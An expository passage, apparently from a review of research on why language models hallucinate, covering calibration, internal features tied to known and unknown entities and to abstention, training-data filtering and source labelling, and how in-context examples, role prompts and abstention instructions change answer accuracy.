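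This loss of calibration may be partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two possible answers, that temperature lowers a probability of 95% to 76%. RLHF had apparently made the models' probabilities too extreme while preserving much of the information about which answers were doubtful.

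Step-by-step reasoning disturbs calibration for another reason. The theory requires a model to be able to predict its final answer before doing the calculation, which it can't do on a hard mathematics problem. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. The most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on a harder set. Because the direction of their calibration error depends on the task, a single correction can't fix it.

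Measuring semantic confidence requires comparing many sampled answers to the same question, but a chat user normally gets only one. Disagreement among the samples can't help the user unless the wording of that one answer reflects it.

### A separate signal for hedging

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls verbal uncertainty, or how uncertain the model's wording sounds. Researchers can add or subtract this direction while the model runs, as they can with Karvonen's skill vector for chess. Verbal uncertainty correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, the disagreement among sampled answers. The gap between the two predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone.

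Adjusting the direction to match the semantic uncertainty reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30% on average. This is a relative reduction, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 14%. The intervention changes how the model words an answer but doesn't give the model new facts. Prompting a model to express its uncertainty is simpler, but *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that prompts have only a limited effect on how well hedges match uncertainty.

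### Features for known and unknown names

A model's internal activity also differs between names it can recall facts about and names it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

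One feature was active mainly on known names of all four types, and another mainly on unknown ones. The second was active on two invented names, the player "Wilson Brown" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much less common, and strengthening the "known" feature made them slightly less common.

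The autoencoder was trained on the base model, but its features also affected refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore probably connected an existing signal to declining to answer, which base models rarely do. Part of the mechanism involves attention heads that copy facts about an entity into the answer. These heads attended less to the entity's name when the "unknown" feature was strong.

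The researchers added a vector about twice as large as the model's total activity at that point, which is far from normal operation. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The signal had little influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

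Other signals vary with the question. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". Among questions the model had answered, the feature distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) used a probe to estimate how much a model knows about an entity before it writes anything. The model hedged on more of the questions about an entity when the estimate was lower. Doubt and wording are therefore loosely connected in post-trained models.

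### A familiar name and an unknown detail

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, answers a question. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Fine-tuning had trained it to decline such questions when acting as an assistant.

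In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan", unlike "Michael Batkin", activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the first group and let the model answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

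This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested detail is not. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and traced what happened:

1. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's name had.
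3. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers.
4. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, so the title of a famous paper in that field was a likely continuation.
5. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write.

When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the "known" features, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model eventually declined to answer. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. The model thus gave a worse answer about the better-known researcher. The riskiest questions are probably about people whose names the model recognizes well enough to suppress the refusal, but whose papers, dates or posts it has not learned.

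This account comes from a few prompts in a single model, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the decision.

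### How the balance tips towards answering

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten post-trained models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured it just before the first token of the reply:

margin = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities. A positive margin favours answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question that no one can answer, so the most likely answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the most likely abstaining token. Across all models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

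The test questions came from three sets. The unanswerable ones had no definite answer, referred to a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required several documents of which one was missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some signal of which questions were unanswerable. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

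To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all gates first towards open and then towards closed. The gates that resisted this pressure marked the important parts, typically about 5% of the total. Parts that promote answering were more common in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining came later, often too weak to reverse the balance. Strengthening either group up to threefold had these average effects:

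| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering parts strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining parts strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduces one kind of error by about as much as it increases the other, so it mostly changes how likely the model is to answer. A small classifier that used the contributions of these parts separately raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and reduced wrong refusals from 32% to 13%. The model therefore loses useful information when it adds the contributions together.

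Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That fits the questions on which the classifier corrects the model, but the classifier still gets 19% of decisions wrong, and on those the signal may be too weak for any control to help. The answering and abstaining parts are also less distinct than their names suggest. When the researchers removed the "answering" parts, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than from answering to abstaining (31.7% versus 3.4%).

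The basic pattern appeared in all ten models, and the classifier also improved decisions in two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. These are still small next to the leading chat models, and a decision measured at the first token may change in a model that reasons at length before replying. The results also depend on the type of question. When a question refers to a missing document or asks about an unknowable future, the prompt often contains clues that a model can learn to recognise. But a question about a little-known researcher's birthday looks like any other birthday question, and the only sign of trouble is that the model can't recall the date.

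## Selecting and labelling the training text

A model learns the mixture of sources in its training text, so developers can start by changing that text. They can remove poor pages, rewrite them, or keep them and label them as poor.

In the earlier example, careful, ordinary and careless writers produce 20%, 60% and 20% of the text, and a sampled answer is right 59% of the time. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the careful writers' pages, 30% of the ordinary writers' and 10% of the careless writers'. Careful writers now produce 44% of the text and careless writers 6%, and a sampled answer is right 73% of the time. But the filter has also cut the collection to 36% of its original size and removed a fifth of the careful writers' pages.

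Developers could instead mark the pages that the filter would keep, train on all the pages, and put the same mark in the prompt. A model that fits the text perfectly would again be right 73% of the time. In practice the two methods differ, because a model trained on the marked pages also learns from the pages that the filter would remove.

### Building a quality classifier

Web collections contain trillions of tokens, far too many for people to grade. Developers usually have a large language model grade a sample, then train a much smaller model to predict those grades for the rest.

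Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare texts in pairs, because its comparisons agreed better with their own ranking of ten documents than its individual grades did. It judged 250,000 pairs on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They then trained a rater to give every text a score s that predicts the outcome of such comparisons:

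P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

A text that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. To select training text, the researchers sampled documents with a chance proportional to e^(s/τ). When τ is close to zero, this takes only the top-rated documents, and when τ is very large, it ignores the ratings. They chose 30 billion of 260 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection:

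| Selection | Average score, ten tasks | Two tests of world knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 | 14.9 |
| Writing style, τ = 2 | 45.0 | 14.1 |
| Facts and trivia, τ = 2 | 46.2 | 15.6 |
| Educational value, top-rated only | 46.7 | 14.4 |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 46.7 | 15.7 |
| Random, 50% more text | 46.8 | 15.9 |

Selecting training documents for educational value improved the model about as much as 50% more training would have, while selecting for polished writing barely helped. Taking only the most educational documents gave the same average score as sampling more loosely, but the model did slightly worse on world knowledge than one trained on a random selection.

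*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) applied the same idea to 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Llama 3, a model from Meta, graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict the grades. Keeping only pages with a grade of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a minimum grade of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. Models with 1.7 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, after training on FineWeb-Edu, and 33% after training on the unfiltered collection. On ARC, a set of school science questions, filtering raised the score from 46% to 57%.

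### Rewriting pages

Filtering at this strength discards more than 90% of the text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested whether a language model can rewrite pages into something more useful. They had small models turn web pages into tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables or mathematics problems, and then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on various mixtures. "Best" and "worst" in the table refer to FineWeb pages with educational grades of 4–5 and 0–1:

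| Training text | Average score, 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Worst pages | 8.83 |
| Best pages | 11.82 |
| DCLM, a web collection filtered by a different classifier | 13.77 |
| Tutorials made from the best pages | 12.32 |
| Half best pages, half tutorials made from the worst pages | 12.99 |
| Half best pages, half tutorials made from the best pages | 14.30 |
| Half best pages, half mathematics problems made from the best pages | 15.31 |

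The choice of classifier matters, since models trained on the pages with the highest educational grades did worse than those trained on DCLM. Rewriting can also make poor pages useful. Replacing half of the best pages with tutorials made from the worst ones raised the score by more than a point. Models trained on tutorials alone did worse than those trained on a mix of tutorials and ordinary pages, because they lost some of their grasp of everyday situations. Using a bigger model for the rewriting helped little, and for mathematics problems, one with 27 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with a billion.

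Part of the gain probably comes from the format of the rewritten text, much of which consists of questions and answers, as the benchmarks do. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that resembles the test. Plain paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14, below DCLM.

The rewritten text also doesn't have to be correct for models trained on it to score well on the benchmarks. In a check of 1,000 mathematics problems each from Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, all of Qwen 3's had a solution section, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet the models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text, since Qwen 3 began 115 of its problems with the same words.

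Rewriting the training text could make false answers more likely, a risk these scores don't measure. The rewriting model relies on the page it is given, so it can turn a forum user's misconception into a tidy table. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models recognise reliable sources partly by their formal style. If so, rewriting everything in one neat format removes a clue that a model trained on the rewritten text could have used.

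### How much raw web text remains

Current models still learn mostly from text that began as web pages, but developers rarely use those pages raw. Even FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, leaves out adult sites, many duplicates and badly formatted pages. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu and a similarly filtered collection of mathematics pages. Niklaus and colleagues call synthetic text a standard part of pretraining and cite several recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. One public collection, Nemotron-CC, contains about two trillion rewritten tokens.

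Companies usually do not disclose the exact mixture of text used to train their commercial chat assistants. Meta and Microsoft, for instance, filtered the training text of Llama 3 and Phi-3 for educational content but did not publish that text.

### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the poor text and labelled it. They split their training text into sentences, or into lines for computer code, and graded each one with an automatic scorer. They inserted a "good" control token before each sentence or line whose grade reached a threshold, and a "bad" one before the rest. The model learned to predict the text together with these control tokens. To get good text, they started the output with the "good" token. They also prevented the model from generating the "bad" token later in the output (*Aligning language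 models with human preferences*, 2024).

They tried this on three problems: insulting language, personal data such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the official style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and about a thirteenth of that, 0.0011, with markers.

For comparison, the researchers also filtered out the documents with the lowest average grades and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering was the best or second-best method at preventing unwanted output, and on code style it did better than the markers. But on personal data and code style it also reduced general ability the most. The researchers measured general ability by how far a model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model. Markers gave the best overall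 compromise, but filtering did better when the task was to write programs that work.

Adding the markers earlier in training gave better results on personal data. The model that had markers throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, where lower is better. Adding them only for the second half of training gave 0.0018, and adding them for roughly the last tenth gave 0.0023.

A model trained this way still learns from the poor text, and a determined user can get it to produce similar text. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that provoke bad output, and after ten rounds the search was still finding prompts that provoked worse output. Models trained on filtered text had the same weakness.

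A reader can tell from a sentence alone whether it is insulting, and a program can check a line of code against a style guide, but neither can determine from the sentence "She was born on 3 July" alone whether it is true. The experiment shows that even a small model can keep good and bad text apart when the labels are correct, but labelling the web for truth would require a scorer that already has the correct answers.

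### Source names and memory

A page's web address is an easier label to obtain, since web archives already record it. The address doesn't show whether the page is reliable, so the model has to learn from the text how reliable each source is.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each biography gave details such as a person's birth date, birthplace and university. These were chosen at random, which let the researchers calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, models stored about one bit per parameter.

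The researchers then added junk data, so that only an eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. Although each useful fact still appeared 100 times, the models stored up to 20 times less useful information than they did without the junk. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, they stored three times less. Adding junk did not reduce the useful information stored when it consisted of repeated biographies of only 1,000 people.

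Putting the same special token before every useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, and removed it when each biography appeared 300 times, although nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia, and argue that a model can discover by itself which sites are worth learning from.

The junk in this experiment consisted of facts too rare to learn, like the birthdays that appear once in a real collection, rather than false or badly written text. The result therefore shows that trying to memorize facts that never recur interferes with memorizing those that do, and that a label reduces this interference. It does not show whether a label helps a model tell true statements from false ones.

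### Changing the source label

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages labelled with their site names. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" preceded every document. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to use the name without learning to predict it. They left the names out of the last 10% of training because a model that had always seen them did badly without them.

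A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. On TruthfulQA the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but the researchers trained each model only once, and a three-point gap on a few hundred questions could be partly luck.

The site name also works as a control when someone uses the model. The researchers put different names before the same questions, without any sample answers:

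| Site name in the prompt | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The weights are the same in all three rows, so the model could already give the extra right answers. Labelling can therefore help show why a model gets an answer wrong. If adding a good label corrects the answer, the model was imitating the wrong kind of page. If the answer is still wrong, the model may not know the right one. On CommonsenseQA, the first case accounts for about six percentage points, while 39% of the answers stayed wrong.

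The comparison doesn't isolate reliability, however, because a trivia site, like the tests, contains questions with short answers, which are uncommon on a forum. It would be fairer to compare two quiz sites, one accurate and one full of mistakes. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string during training, and the average score stayed at 56.7. Labels that show which pages belong together evidently help the model, even when the labels are meaningless.

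Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data and tests. When they instead mixed labelled and unlabelled pages throughout training, full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 if the prompt contained five sample answers, but only to 46.9 if it contained none. Labelling pages with their educational grade didn't help. The training text, FineWeb-Edu, had already been stripped of low-graded pages, so the remaining pages differed little in grade. Asking the model trained with these labels for the top grade still raised its score slightly, from 46.6 to 47.0.

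### What quality scores miss

None of the four qualities that QuRating rates is truth. "Facts and trivia" measures how many facts a text contains, whether or not they are correct. Educational value is also hard to grade. Wettig and colleagues found that some pages got high ratings because they were about schools or universities, although they taught nothing. A filter based on these ratings would probably keep a well-organised lesson that says goldfish forget everything after three seconds, and might remove a blunt forum post that corrects it. The grading model may also have learned the same misconception.

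Filters can remove rare facts along with poor writing. FineWeb-Edu contains proportionally less text about entertainment, business and places than the collection it came from, and many little-known people appear only on such pages. If a filter deletes the only obituary that gives someone's birthday, the model can't learn the date. If it deletes one of two, the birthday becomes a singleton. The singleton rate of the whole collection may still fall, because pages on school subjects repeat the same facts, but that doesn't help a user who asks about a minor actor. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a model may remember common facts better without the rare ones.

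Training on better sources doesn't teach a model to abstain either. Encyclopedia authors, like forum users, leave out what they don't know, so a model that has learned to write like an encyclopedia will complete "She was born on" with a date whether or not it has stored the right one. Prompting the model to write like a good source may even make the guess more convincing, because it will be written in an encyclopedia's tone.

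## What prompts and in-context examples change

Unlike filtering and labelling, a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change the answer a great deal because the model computes every probability from the text so far. The training text comes from a mixture of sources, so the prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing and whose answers to predict.

### Examples as evidence

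In-context examples are sample questions and answers placed in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives GPT-3 the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The most probable next word is "Polish", but without the first two lines, "a physicist" would fit just as well. Nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, so we need to explain why it can.

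Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the layout of a short biography. A model has to infer the concept from the early sentences to predict the later ones well. Applied to a prompt, the same inference picks out what the examples have in common. The formula is that of the source mixture, with concepts in place of writer types. With n examples in the prompt, the evidence multiplies the weight of a wrong concept c, relative to the right one c*, by

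exp(n · r), where r = (1/n) ln [P(prompt | c) / P(prompt | c*)]

If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

The careful, ordinary and careless writers from the earlier example show how fast this can happen. They are right 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. The table assumes that one writer's answers are independent of each other and that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones:

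| Examples in the prompt | Careful | Ordinary | Careless | Next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 20% | 59% |
| 3 right answers | 57% | 43% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 10 right answers | 97% | 3% | 0% | 94% |
| 3 wrong answers | 0% | 27% | 73% | 31% |
| 10 wrong answers | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 20% |

Each right answer in the prompt multiplies the weight of ordinary writers relative to careful ones by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which makes r about −0.46. Accuracy can't rise above 95%, however many right answers the prompt contains, because careful writers are right only 95% of the time.

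Real prompts fit the theory less neatly because a list of examples is an unlikely text. In an ordinary biography, for instance, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German". Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still infer the right concept if the examples do more to distinguish it from other concepts than these odd transitions do to obscure it. Their proof assumes a perfectly fitted model and simple, artificial documents. Small networks trained on such documents learned from examples, and did better with more and longer ones.

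*AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large models are not strictly Bayesian. In the example above, a strictly Bayesian model's second answer would be right 59% of the time on average, the same as its first. Researchers have found that language models violate this kind of equality, so Bayesian theory only approximates their behavior.

### Which parts of an example matter

If examples mainly identify the task, their answers may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and models usually still did better than with no examples. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Replacing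 the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly.

Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. But the loss from wrong labels varies widely around the average from task to task. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) examined 17 classification datasets separately and found that each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average, and by 0.8 on a set of hate-speech posts. At the average rate, random labels on a two-way task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, since half of them would be wrong. Labels mattered least on tasks that the models could hardly do, which makes the small average loss less surprising.

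Random labels also contain no rule for a model to infer. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues therefore reversed every label, so that good film reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below guessing, so it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. GPT-3 never fell clearly below guessing. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the reversed label for about 52% of reviews, no better than guessing. Only fairly capable models seem able to follow a rule that contradicts the usual meaning of words.

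Correct examples can also make a model's answers worse. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) attributes this to examples whose inputs differ in wording or type from the user's question. Such examples suggest the wrong context, even though their answers are right. Three correctly answered questions from a children's quiz, for example, may be a poor guide to the kind of answer a user needs about contract law.

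### Making a base model answer

A base model has no fixed role as an assistant, so the text before a question makes a large difference. The continuations below are invented for illustration:

| Text before "How long is a goldfish's memory?" | Plausible continuation |
|---|---|
| None | "How long do goldfish live? How big should the tank be?" |
| Careless answers, such as "yeah we only use 10% of our brains, look it up" | "like 3 seconds lol" |
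| Careful answers, such as "No. Brain scans show activity throughout the brain." | "Months, not seconds. Goldfish can be trained to respond to a feeding signal." |

A question with no text before it looks like part of a list of questions, so a base model may continue with another question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the common failures of base models, along with repeating the question and adding background instead of answering.

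Their remedy, which they named URIAL, puts the same text before every question. It consists of a description of a helpful, honest assistant and three sample answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The sample answers open in a friendly way, go through the details, often as a numbered list, and end with a short summary. GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5:

| Model | Prompt | Helpfulness | Factuality |
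|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | Question in a template | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | Question | 4.10 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B, base | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Question | 4.36 | 4.29 |

The three sample answers are about renewable energy, interrogating a suspect and a friend who stole money. They can't have taught the model the facts behind a one-point gain in factuality on 800 other questions, so most of those facts must already have been in the weights. Some of the gain may also come from presentation, since GPT-4 graded whole replies and an orderly reply can look more accurate.

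Lin and colleagues also compared base and chat models token by token. They let the chat version of Llama 2 write a reply, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on tokens that convey style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they differed more often near the start of the reply.

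Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training mainly teaches style. But at every step the base model was continuing the chat model's text rather than its own. If agreement at each token were independent, the two models would have the same top choice at every token of a 20-token reply only 0.6% of the time. A single early token can also determine whether the model refuses ("Sorry") or answers ("The"), so a shift in few tokens can still greatly change how often a model abstains.

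### How far three examples go

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 graded the replies, with 10 as the top score:

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
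| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched or beat tuning on the first reply for only two of the models tested, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It fell further behind on the second reply, partly because its sample conversations had only one reply each. Two-turn samples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples helped only if they were very good, and the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

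Some of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. At temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, the base Mistral model scored 6.61 without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures, the base model without examples did much worse, while the tuned model's scores hardly changed. Tuning had apparently concentrated the probability on good continuations, so even random draws were usually acceptable.

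The sample answers made a clear difference to Mistral's scores, but the written description of a good assistant did not. This is consistent with the model treating the prompt as text to continue. Text that contains three good answers will probably continue with a fourth, whereas a request for honest and helpful answers may well be followed by poor ones.

Zhao and colleagues also found that Min and colleagues' result does not carry over to open-ended answers. With six correct examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first reply. When the researchers shifted the answers so that each was paired with the wrong question, the score dropped to 2.13, well below the 6.25 it got with no examples. An open-ended answer paired with the wrong question is an example of ignoring the question, whereas a misplaced label is still one of the possible labels.

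### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many users begin a prompt with a line like "You are an experienced lawyer." Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated this in *ExpertPrompting*. For each instruction, GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed description of a suitable expert, such as a physicist for a question about atoms, and then answered in that role. In 500 comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the expert's answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary one 23%. But the expert answers were 28% longer, and nobody checked which answers were correct.

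Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested whether giving a model a role in the prompt makes its answers more accurate. They tried 162 roles, such as ecologist and mother, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters. No role gave significantly better accuracy than a prompt without one, and some gave worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than others.

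Choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy a great deal, but Zheng and colleagues could not find a reliable way to predict which role that would be. The possible gain is partly an artefact of picking the role after seeing the correct answers. Even if the 162 roles only added noise to a four-way choice, at least one of them would nearly always lead to the right letter.

Giving a model a role changes what it writes but doesn't reliably make its answers more accurate. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that results varied more across roles than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in all seven models they tested. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports somewhat better results for expert roles, which often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite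 colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

An expert role is therefore a reasonable way to get a fuller or more technical answer, but not evidence that the answer is right.

### Asking for steps

An instruction to reason step by step works differently from a role, because the model does more computation before it answers. In the snowballing experiments, this helped older models with questions about prime numbers and flight routes. Many current models have a reasoning effort setting that serves the same purpose. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, higher effort helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini 3.1 Pro not at all.

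Extra reasoning steps are most useful when the model has the relevant facts but fails to combine them. They can also help it recall a related fact that narrows the choice. They don't help with an arbitrary date that the model never stored, because it can't work out the date from other facts.

### Permission to abstain

A prompt can also tell a model what to do when it is unsure. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared several such prompts on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many little-known subjects. One prompt only asked for an answer. Another told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Their own prompt, I-CALM, asked for a confidence figure, announced a payoff of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and listed five principles such as telling the truth. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them:

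| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, share of answers | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Bare | 97% | 53% | 45% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29% | 22% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 36% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Bare | 99.9% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70% | 33% | 48% | 23% |
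| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 48% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bare | 96% | 68% | 31% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 22% | 23% |

Simply telling GPT-5 mini that it could decline to answer removed almost nine-tenths of its wrong answers, but also half of its right ones. Llama stopped answering almost entirely. On Gemini, one sentence giving this permission worked about as well as the full I-CALM.

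Zong and colleagues tested whether the models had abstained on the right questions by making them answer the ones they had declined. With a prompt that simply permitted abstention, GPT-5 mini had abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. With I-CALM, the figures were 64% and 19%, so I-CALM separated the two groups better but let more errors through. Asking the model for its confidence seems to prevent excessive abstention, since removing that request from I-CALM cut the share of questions answered from 56% to 25%.

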